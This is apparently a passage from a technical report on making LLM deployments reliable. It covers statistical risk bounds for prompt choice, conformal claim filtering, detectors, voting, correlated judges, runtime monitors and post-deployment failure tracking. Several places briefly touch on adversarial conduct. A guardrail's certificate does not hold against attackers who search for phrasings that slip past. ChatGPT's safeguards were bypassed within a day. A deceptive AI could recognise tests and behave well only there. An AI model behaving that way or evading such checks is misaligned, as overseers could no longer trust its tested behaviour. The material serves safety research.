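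Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe a general version of this approach called learn-then-test. It starts by assuming that every candidate setting is unacceptable, and accepts a setting only if the data make that assumption implausible. Ordinary tuning picks the setting with the best score, which may have scored best by chance.

The shop can avoid the correction if it has a second sample. It chooses a prompt on the first sample and tests only that prompt on the second. In the example, the lucky prompt would probably fail about 30 times on 1,000 fresh questions, and the exact bound would be about 4%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a procedure of this type to decide which answers to mathematical problems to accept. The procedure certified a setting in 12 of 20 random splits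 of the data.

Developers often choose prompts using far smaller samples. *ESPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, selects from about ten candidates using 30 examples. It redraws the 30 examples with replacement 20 times and takes the prompt that wins most often. This favours a prompt whose lead doesn't depend on one or two examples, but every redraw comes from the same 30. Even a single prompt that passed all 30, with no selection, could have a true failure rate of up to 9.5%.

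### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, combine these tools into a procedure for choosing a prompt:

1. The deployer writes a set of candidate prompts.
2. The deployer chooses a loss, which scores each output from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). For the shop, a false answer scores 1 and any other answer 0.
3. The deployer draws a calibration sample of inputs at random from the population that the system will face, runs every prompt on it and scores the outputs.
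4. The program calculates an upper bound on the risk of each prompt, with a correction for the number of prompts. The risk can be the average loss or another summary of the losses.
5. The program returns every prompt whose bound is below the deployer's limit $\alpha$.

If $\hat P$ is the returned set and $R(p)$ the true risk of prompt $p$, then

$$\Pr\big(R(p) \leq \alpha \text{ for every } p \in \hat P\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

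The probability refers to the draw of the calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Because the statement covers every prompt in the set, the deployer can use the same sample to pick the most helpful one. The set can be empty. If the shop's best prompt had 20 failures, it would qualify under the corrected exact bound with a limit of 4%, but no prompt would qualify with a limit of 3%.

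An average can hide very bad outputs. For example, two chatbot prompts could both produce replies with an average toxicity score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the first prompt, every reply scores 0.05. With the second, 95% of replies score 0 and 5% score 1, so some users receive extremely toxic replies. Zollo and colleagues therefore also bound measures of outcomes for the worst-served part of the population. Value at risk is the score that a chosen share of replies, such as 92.5%, doesn't exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average score among the remaining 7.5%. At 92.5%, value at risk is 0.05 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, so it favours the prompt that produces extremely toxic replies. Conditional value at risk is 0.05 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so it favours the first.

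In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 user messages with Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. Separate programs scored toxicity and helpfulness. On fresh test messages, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness failed this requirement, while the most helpful prompt in the returned set met it. The two prompts differed only in generic phrases: one told the chatbot to "share wisdom, and be friendly", and the other mentioned "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". Hardly anyone could have predicted from this wording which prompt would produce less toxic replies. The requirement also sets no toxicity limit for up to 7.5% of replies, which would be 15,000 a month at the shop's volume of 200,000 conversations.

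*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model that reads incoming messages and blocks attacks, limiting the share of attacks it misses. A program writes candidate prompts using training data, then uses separate data to calculate an exact bound on each prompt's miss rate, with the Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts whose bound meets the target, it chooses the one that lets through the most harmless messages. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none. On four datasets, the chosen prompts' miss rates stayed within the target on fresh test data.

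A developer would normally look at the missed attacks, rewrite the prompt and test again. Repeating this on the same data gradually fits the prompt to the test, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't help because the later prompts depend on the earlier results. Jawad and colleagues therefore restrict the information the search receives from the protected data. Once a new prompt does well enough on the training data, the program compares the prompt's bound on that data with its bound on the protected data. If the training bound is more cautious, the search receives only that bound. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure from the protected data and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

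The certificate covers only attacks drawn from the same population as the sample, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who searches for a phrasing that succeeds.

### Withholding uncertain claims

Prompt Risk Control accepts or rejects a whole prompt. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) keeps the prompt and removes parts of the output. A program splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for instance by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the claim. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and joins the rest. When GPT-4 described four people called John Estes, the filtered answer kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes.

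The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs no model of how the errors arise. For each of $n$ calibration questions, people check the claims and find the lowest threshold above which every remaining claim is true. The program sorts these thresholds and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the filter's threshold is the 90th lowest of those questions' lowest safe thresholds. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new question's threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case every claim in the filtered answer is true. Random draws from one population are always exchangeable.

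Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three collections, checking GPT-4's claims by hand. On biographies, deleting roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. On mathematical problems, deleting a tenth had a similar effect.

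The stated level is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the measured share varied with a standard deviation of about nine points. A deployer has only one calibration sample and might well get 71% with a target of 80%. Larger samples reduce this variation, and Prompt Risk Control limits it explicitly through $\delta$.

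A related technique, conformal risk control, replaces the all-or-nothing requirement with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The deployer takes the least strict threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(t) + 1}{n+1} \leq \alpha,$$

where $\hat R(t)$ is the average loss on the calibration sample. The expected loss on a new input is then at most $\alpha$. For example, the shop could withhold any answer below a confidence threshold and count a loss of 1 for each false answer it sends. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 1%, it could choose the least strict threshold at which at most nine false answers got through.

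Other researchers have adapted the method to outputs in which claims depend on one another. Deleting one step of a calculation can leave the next without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps only sets of claims that are coherent as well as true. A summary can fail by omitting important content, so *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) develops a guarantee about retaining it.

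### Answers emptied of content

An empty answer counts as a success under the conformal guarantee because it contains no false claim, and noncommittal statements can pass for the same reason. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that tells the model to give "I don't know" the full score of 1.0, because it isn't a false claim.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how often this happens in systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. The study tested two small models on three question sets. Without filtering, 56–76% of answers contained only supported claims. Filtering with a target of 95% raised this to 96–97%, but only 10–51% of answers had any content left. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the question sets.

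| Questions | Target | Answers with any content | Share of those fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On TriviaQA, the stricter filter made the remaining answers much more reliable. On Natural Questions, it barely improved them, and the overall figure rose almost entirely because the filter deleted answers. The filter scored claims by their similarity to relevant documents, but a false claim can score as high as a true one, in which case a stricter threshold removes both. The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the scores, but the filter needs good scores to leave useful answers.

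Part of the loss comes from the small calibration samples. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time. At a target of 95%, the formula selects position 30, the highest threshold in the sample, so a single question with a high-confidence false claim set the filter for all questions. The expected success rate is 30/31, or 96.8%, close to what they measured. A larger sample would allow a slightly looser filter. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether claims had support, which makes all the percentages less certain.

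Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, likewise found many empty or uninformative answers at strict targets. They propose also measuring how often an answer contains enough correct information to resolve the question. In their tests, larger scoring models didn't consistently do better. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat large ones while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

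### When deployment differs from calibration

All these bounds assume that the calibration inputs resemble those in deployment. To test what happens when they don't, Chen and colleagues set a threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, with the largest drop on mathematical problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. When they also put enough such claims into the calibration data, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty.

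Zollo and colleagues offer a method for handling shifts in which the mix of inputs changes but the losses for any given input don't. The deployer needs scored examples from the old population and unscored ones from the new. A program estimates how common each old input is in the new population relative to the old, keeps inputs with a probability proportional to that ratio, and calculates the bound from those it kept. It then loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

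One test used 40,000 scored messages from ordinary chatbot use and 38,961 unscored messages that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The bound calculated from the ordinary messages put the median toxicity of replies below 0.00078, but the true median on the hostile messages was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the true value. A bound on the median also doesn't limit how toxic the worse half of the replies can be.

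The correction also discards data. If the largest ratio is $b$, the program keeps on average only $n/b$ of the $n$ examples, as Zollo and colleagues explain. In the earlier example, the share of callers claiming to be a customer's spouse rose from 0.1% to 10%, a ratio of 100, so about ten of 1,000 tested conversations would remain. Even if none contained a failure, the exact bound would be 26%. The shop would do better to collect more conversations with such callers and calculate a separate bound for each group. It could then combine the bounds for any mix of callers, as long as the assistant's failure rate within each group stayed the same.

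Neither remedy works for a shift nobody has observed, because both require at least a sample of the new inputs. When customers ask a new kind of question, the deployer can collect that sample only after the assistant has started answering such questions.

### Wrong labels, averages and changed models

If the people or programs that judge the outputs miss failures, the bound will be too low however large the sample. Suppose the shop's reviewers notice only half of the false answers. The 2.9% bound then applies only to noticed false answers, and the true limit is about 5.8%. Many deployers have a language model judge the outputs because people are expensive. Farzaneh and Simeone describe prediction-powered inference, a way to correct for the model's mistakes. People check a random part of the sample, and the deployer estimates the model's bias from the differences between their verdicts and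 the model's. A tight bound requires more human checks when the model is wrong more often.

The loss also has to match what users experience. In a programming experiment, Zollo and colleagues counted a failure only if all ten programs a model wrote for a task failed their tests. That is reasonable if software runs the tests and picks a working program, but a user who receives only one program could see a failure rate far higher than the bound.

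Even a correct bound applies only to the average failure rate over inputs, so it doesn't distinguish random failures from systematic ones. The shop can calculate bounds for groups it can identify, such as customers who write in a second language, but it needs a separate sample for each group and must divide the error probability $\delta$ among them. Zollo and colleagues point out that their method gives no guarantee for any individual.

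The bound applies only to the configuration tested. Many deployers use a model through a provider's service, where an update could invalidate the bound without their knowledge. They can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and repeating the calibration whenever the configuration changes.

### Why the bounds are weak for very rare failures

The rule of three requires 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a prompt's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Choosing among 20 prompts with the Bonferroni correction doubles this to about 600,000 tests per prompt, or 12 million in total. Choosing a prompt on a small sample and then testing only that one takes far fewer tests. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 15 billion tests even without a single failure, because its bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

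Conformal methods have a similar minimum sample size. With $n$ calibration answers, the error rate $\alpha$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a target of five nines needs at least 99,999 answers, with every claim checked. If there are fewer, the method can only justify a filter that deletes everything. Bounds on value at risk don't help either, because a limit that covers 92.5% of replies is unaffected by a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

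## Detecting and correcting wrong outputs during operation

The shop can use a bound on the failure rate to estimate roughly how many false answers to expect, but not to identify them. To stop individual failures, it needs a closed loop, in which a detector checks each output and the result determines what happens next. If the detector passes an answer, the software sends it to the customer. If the detector flags it, the software can run the model again, have the answer repaired, or hand the case to a member of staff. Once an answer has taken effect, the shop can only undo it, for instance by reversing a refund.

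### How many failures escape

Two numbers describe a detector. Its recall $r$ is the share of failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of correct outputs that it flags. If the model's failure rate is $F$ and somebody puts every flagged failure right, then

$$\text{residual failure rate} = F(1-r), \qquad \text{share of outputs flagged} = Fr + (1-F)\,a.$$

Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of a million calls, and a detector flags 90% of the failures and 2% of the correct outputs. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 failures and misses 1,000. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 correct outputs. Fewer than a third of the 28,800 flagged outputs are real failures. Checking the flagged outputs at a minute each would take staff 480 hours, compared with almost 16,700 hours for all million outputs.

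The residual rate is 0.1% only if the staff recognise every failure they review. If they approve one in ten of the 9,000, another 900 failures reach customers, nearly doubling the total.

This detector adds one nine. To get from a 1% failure rate to five nines, the shop would need one that misses at most 1 failure in 1,000. By the rule of three, testers would have to see the detector flag 3,000 failures without missing any to show that it is this good. At a failure rate of 1%, finding 3,000 failures means checking about 300,000 outputs, the same number as for a direct test of five nines. Testers can save work by planting errors, but planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own.

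### Retries and votes

Instead of involving staff, the shop could run the model again after every flag until the detector passes an answer. If each run has the same independent chance of failing, the odds that the accepted answer is wrong are

$$\frac{F}{1-F} \times \frac{1-r}{1-a}.$$

In the example, this comes to about 1 in 970, or 0.1%. More retries don't improve it, because every new answer goes through the same imperfect check.

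Retrying can also cancel the benefit of the detector. Suppose that 1% of inputs always produce a wrong answer, and that the detector misses each wrong answer with a probability of 10%, independently of earlier attempts. Within ten attempts on one of these inputs, there is a 65% chance that the detector misses a wrong answer. With unlimited retries, it eventually misses one for every such input, so the failure rate returns to 1%. The shop should therefore limit retries and then hand the case to a person.

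Voting needs no detector. The software runs the model three times and takes the answer that at least two runs agree on. If each run fails independently with probability $F$, and wrong answers always agree with each other, the vote fails with probability

$$3F^2(1-F) + F^3,$$

which is about 0.03% for $F$ = 1%. If 1% of inputs always fail, all three runs give wrong answers on those inputs and the vote changes nothing.

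| Pattern of failures | One run | Majority of three | Detector, staff correct flagged failures | Detector, retries until an answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 1% of the time | 1% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% of inputs always fail | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Real systems have both kinds of failure, as gpt-oss-20b's trouble with two sevenths showed. If half of the failures were systematic, a majority vote over three runs would leave a failure rate of just over 0.5%, so the shop would pay for three times as many runs to halve its failures.

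### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most striking success of voting so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier work, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

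Meyerson and colleagues split the task so that each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call. Since no call receives the earlier steps, a long history can't distract the model.

For each move, the program collects answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. If $q$ is the chance that a single vote is right, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

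$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}.$$

With voting, the odds that a move fails are the odds that a single vote is wrong, raised to the power $k$. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and $k = 3$, a move fails about once in a billion times, and the chance of at least one failure in a million moves is about 0.1%.

The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If 1% of votes are wrong, a lead of 4 votes gives a 99% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, and a lead of 6 is enough for a billion. The total cost for $s$ steps therefore grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. Assigning more moves to each call would cost far more, because a vote then supports the right answer only if every move in it is right. With 1,000 moves per call and the same 1% error rate per move, the total would be about 23,000 times higher by the cost formula.

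The program also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't fit the required format, and asks for another. Roughly one in 1,000 answers was wrong at lengths up to about 700 tokens, compared with about one in ten at greater lengths. Long answers were so rare that they hardly affected the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers helped more by reducing the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, one or two such moves would be expected in the whole run. There were many more when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and far fewer when it discarded them.

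Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with $k = 3$. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One successful run is weak evidence about how often the system would finish the whole puzzle, but much stronger evidence about how often it gets a single move wrong. If the moves count as independent trials, a million without an error put that rate below about 3 in a million.

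On one move, the program needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk when the top disk was disk 2, so it moved disk 13 onto the peg. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the program counted them as different candidates, which split the wrong votes. Meyerson and colleagues don't know why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

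### What ordinary tasks lack

The result depends on conditions that much ordinary work doesn't meet. The prompt contained a complete strategy, whereas an agent repairing a program has to work out the steps. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by checking for exact matches. Two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word, and a model that judges whether they mean the same thing can make mistakes too. The model also needed no history beyond the current position and the last move, while a customer's remark at the start of a conversation may matter twenty turns later.

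Sampling a move several times was also harmless, because no move took effect until after the vote. An agent can similarly propose a refund three times before paying it once, but it can't vote on the result of an experiment that it can run only once.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, which they chose to test whether models can carry out long plans. Still, the example suggests that ordinary software could also do many of the tasks that meet all the conditions. In a preliminary experiment, they had models decide how to split the work as well. Voting raised the success rate on multiplications of two six-digit numbers to the target of 95%. This experiment is closer to open-ended work, though arithmetic still has exact answers.

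Another condition is that the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes how this condition fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where red and blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13 checkers of each colour. Using a separate call for each move, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve it with up to 11 checkers of each colour but not with more, and voting didn't remove this limit.

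The model's error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. On those few, it typically left out one red checker when copying a long row of identical letters. If the right answer has a 40% chance per vote and all other votes go to one wrong answer, voting with $k = 3$ reduces the chance of getting the move right to 23%, and more votes reduce it further.

When the model's votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have it look ahead. The model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the program counts how often each version of the disputed move appears in these sequences. This works because a move can be easier to get right in the middle of a sequence than at the start. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this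 method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 checkers per colour, though it used almost five times as many tokens as simple voting.

### Tests and disagreement as detectors

The program in *LEAD* detects errors by checking whether samples disagree, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. This works well for random errors but poorly for systematic ones, because it fails when all the samples agree on the same wrong answer. If each independent vote has a 50% chance of going to a particular wrong answer, 13 votes all go to it about once in 8,000 times. If the chance is 95%, 17 votes all go to it 42% of the time, and 70 votes still do so 3% of the time. With 17 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2's samples agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes from 17 to 70 to avoid near-certain failure.

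An executable test can catch systematic failures because it compares the output with a requirement rather than with more output from the same model. For example, a test can run an agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. If those answers are correct, the test raises no false alarms about the cases it covers.

A test's recall depends on how many inputs a fault affects. If the agent's code gives wrong results on half of all inputs, a test with 20 random inputs will almost certainly reveal the fault. If the code is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, the same test will miss it 98% of the time. Testers can do better by choosing inputs where mistakes are likely, such as a refund of exactly $50, but they have to think of those inputs first.

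A test that covers the whole requirement can catch every wrong output. For example, a program can find wrong moves in both puzzles without a vote by checking every move against the rules. Most requirements for a customer-service assistant, such as giving truthful advice, have no such test, so deployers use judges that can also make mistakes.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A language model can judge almost any output, and a panel of models might make up for the errors of each judge. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much a panel helps. Their 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items in four tests: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception.

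In this account, each judge has an internal score for an item, made up of a part shared with the other judges and a part of its own. The latent error correlation $\rho$ is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the shared part. At $\rho = 0$ the judges err independently, and at $\rho = 1$ equally accurate judges always give the same verdict.

Samples from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority therefore gained almost nothing. Judges from different model families had an average correlation of about 0.6, among those pairs for which Li and Hai could estimate it. Their formula gives the error rate that remains in an unlimited panel of equally good judges, each right with probability $q$ and voting by majority:

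$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 14%. An unlimited panel of independent judges would have an error rate of zero, but this one only gets from 20% to 14%.

Requiring every judge to approve is stricter, but correlated errors weaken this rule too. Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 20% of bad outputs. If their errors were independent, all five would approve a bad output only 0.03% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, they all approve it about 3.6% of the time, more than a hundred times as often.

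Deployers can still reduce losses by choosing how many approvals to require. If passing a bad output is much worse than blocking a good one, the panel should require more than a majority. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is reduced the total loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it by about 3% more.

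Li and Hai measured shared errors among judges, but a judge can also share errors with the model whose output it checks. For example, the shop may accept returns of sale items for only 14 days, while most shops in the training data allow 30. A model that writes "30 days" because that is the usual period may also approve "30 days" when reviewing the answer. It would probably catch "300 days", so a test with such errors planted in it would overestimate the model's recall. Many of the faults in Li and Hai's tests were also planted, including all those in the mathematics and programming tests.

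Shared errors also mean that the benefits of different safeguards don't multiply. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time. Half of these failures are random slips, of which a judge catches 95%, and half are misconceptions that the judge shares, of which it catches 30%. The judge alone leaves a failure rate of about 0.38%. Adding a majority vote of three before the judge only lowers this to about 0.35%, because the judge would have caught most of the slips that the vote removes.

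New evidence, such as a photograph of a damaged item, helps more than adding judges of the same kind. A judge given the shop's returns policy can check a claim of "30 days" against the text. Pan and colleagues warn that an extra agent with no new information may lose details when it passes on the others' work.

### A model reviewing its own answer

In self-review, a model rechecks its own answer without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. Self-review worked best on satisfiability problems, where the model must find true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Self-review removed 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all cases.

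When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, and 38% of the answers that had been right became wrong. On HLE, a set of expert-level questions, more than three quarters of its right answers became wrong, but it corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. Only 11% of its first answers on HLE were right, so many of the right ones may have been lucky guesses that the review replaced with other guesses.

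Asking a model to review its answer can also prompt it to change the answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words. When Haiku reviewed its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

Self-review becomes riskier as the first answers get better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. On the satisfiability problems, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and spoiled 0.5% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%. If a system with a 1% failure rate corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, its failure rate would fall only to about 0.8%, and more than half of the remaining failures would be answers that the review had spoiled. If a program can check the answers, the shop should use it to find the wrong ones and have the model revise only those.

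Agents also correct some errors without being told to review their work. In *MASIF* (2026), which studied local errors in multi-agent systems, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same or the next turn in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. Some of the remaining errors were harmless because they had no effect or occurred in work that the system later abandoned. Still, a deployer can't expect an agent to detect most of its own errors.

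### What people catch

People can bring knowledge that no model in the system has, but they see only part of the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a lead agent and several subagents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subagents' errors. The lead agent caught 41–48% of all recorded errors, including many of its own, though it also made 45–61% of them.

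These percentages don't measure recall, because they exclude errors that everyone missed, and because the person had no chance to catch errors that an agent had already fixed. The kinds of errors are more informative. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical and scientific sense. The person also introduced some errors, mostly by misreading the status of the experiment or misestimating a quantity.

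These complementary strengths matter more than which detector has the highest average recall. The shop could have a program check amounts and order numbers, have a judge compare each answer with the returns policy, and reserve its staff for unusual requests. It would need to measure how many failures get past all three, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that their misses are independent.

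All these rates apply to accidental failures, and an output that someone designed to pass a check may pass it far more often.

### When the check comes too late

A detector can prevent a failure only if the software holds the output until the verdict arrives. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes events that a monitor only observes from operations that the software holds back for a decision. Once a payment has gone out, or the deadline for a decision has passed, the software can only raise an alarm or try to undo the action, even if the verdict is correct.

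Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents all unsafe effects under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the monitor, the software must decide on one operation at a time, the monitor must reject every unsafe operation, and a rejection or a fault must stop the operation. An imperfect detector fails the third condition, and many systems fail the fourth. If the detector crashes or takes too long, the software must either block the operation or let it through, which keeps the service running but violates the fourth condition. A shop might send a message about opening hours unchecked but hold a refund until the detector has checked it.

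A monitor also has to distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed action. If it records an unapproved refund request as a permanent violation, it may later reject valid refunds, including a corrected retry, even after the manager has approved them. Ferrando's solution is to keep the attempt in the records but judge each new request by what has actually happened.

Some outputs, such as another customer's address, cause harm as soon as somebody reads them, so the shop can rely only on checks that finish before the message is sent. It can delay an email by a few minutes to give a slow detector time to work, but customers in a live chat won't wait that long.

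Even a harmless-looking error is hard to correct once other people have acted on it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that specifies how to correct a verdict after publication. They also note that an automated fact-checker usually gives only a label, such as "true", so its confident mistakes look the same as its correct answers. If the shop's assistant stored the document behind each answer, staff who found an error in a document could at least look up which customers had received answers based on it.

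### Correcting the system after deployment

Failures that get through can still help prevent later ones. Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), a procedure from industrial engineering. It is a slower closed loop that changes the system itself and not just one output.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wrongly promised 30 days for returning a sale item. The shop first records the conversation, the model and prompt versions, the documents in the context, the harm, and how long the error went unnoticed. It then looks for the cause. If the assistant never received the returns policy, the shop can change the search so that it always retrieves the policy. If the assistant received an old version, the shop can remove that document. If it received the right version but did not follow it, the shop can add a check on the answer.

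After the correction, the shop should rerun the failed conversation several times, along with variations of it and earlier cases it had fixed. It should also test a fresh sample of ordinary questions, because a correction can break something that worked before.

The shop also needs to notice changes in the failure rate that nobody complains about. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs, such as whether customers have started to ask about new subjects, and the outputs, such as how often the assistant declines to answer or staff overrule it. An alarm that reacts to small changes will often go off when nothing is wrong, while a less sensitive one will let more failures through before it goes off.

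This delay can be long for rare failures. At 200,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about two failures a month. Suppose an update by the model's provider raises the rate tenfold, and the shop's rule is to investigate whenever it sees three or more failures in a week. Before the update, the rule would raise a false alarm about once every year and a half. After the update, it would have an 84% chance of detecting the change within the first week, but about five failures would have occurred by then. If the shop noticed only one failure in five, that chance would be less than 7%.

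Pan and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why such records need to include exposure. Companies testing these cars in California must report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. The table gives the figures for December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2%, could be chance |
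| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1%, could be chance |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Its decline in disengagements can't be distinguished from chance once the analysis accounts for their full month-to-month variation, which a simpler analysis would underestimate. Even the clear declines at Cruise and Pony AI could partly reflect a change of routes. Disengagements are also not crashes, and they don't include dangerous manoeuvres where the car stays in autonomous mode.

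For an agent, the number of tool calls or hours of work could replace miles as the measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues find that no public collection yet combines agents' failures with their exposure and the model version, tools and permissions in use. A company can keep such records for its own agent and use them to check whether a correction reduced the failure rate or the agent just did less work that month.

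## Guarantees and closed-loop correction compared

Recording failures and removing their causes is a sensible policy for a team that can tolerate the failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of systems whose failures could be catastrophic should also provide quantitative safety guarantees, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

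### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues' argument against relying on tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test shows how a system behaves on the inputs somebody tried. Any conclusion about other inputs assumes that deployment will resemble the test.
2. For advanced AI this assumption is likely to fail. Attackers look for untried inputs, widespread use of AI creates new situations, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only there.
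3. Where a failure would be catastrophic, developers need high confidence about the untried inputs too.
4. Therefore they need an argument that covers those inputs, and tests alone can't supply one.

ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, for example, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports both approaches, since engineers developed the theory partly by studying collapsed bridges.

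The proposed guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The shop's refund limit is a small example of this scheme. The specification is that no customer receives more than $50 a day without approval. The world model describes which commands move money and what the payment system does with them. The proof would show that the monitor's code never lets through a command that would break the limit. Without a world model, the shop could prove facts only about the commands, not about what customers receive.

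The language model can remain a black box, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to find many of the proofs. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, which is far easier than finding one.

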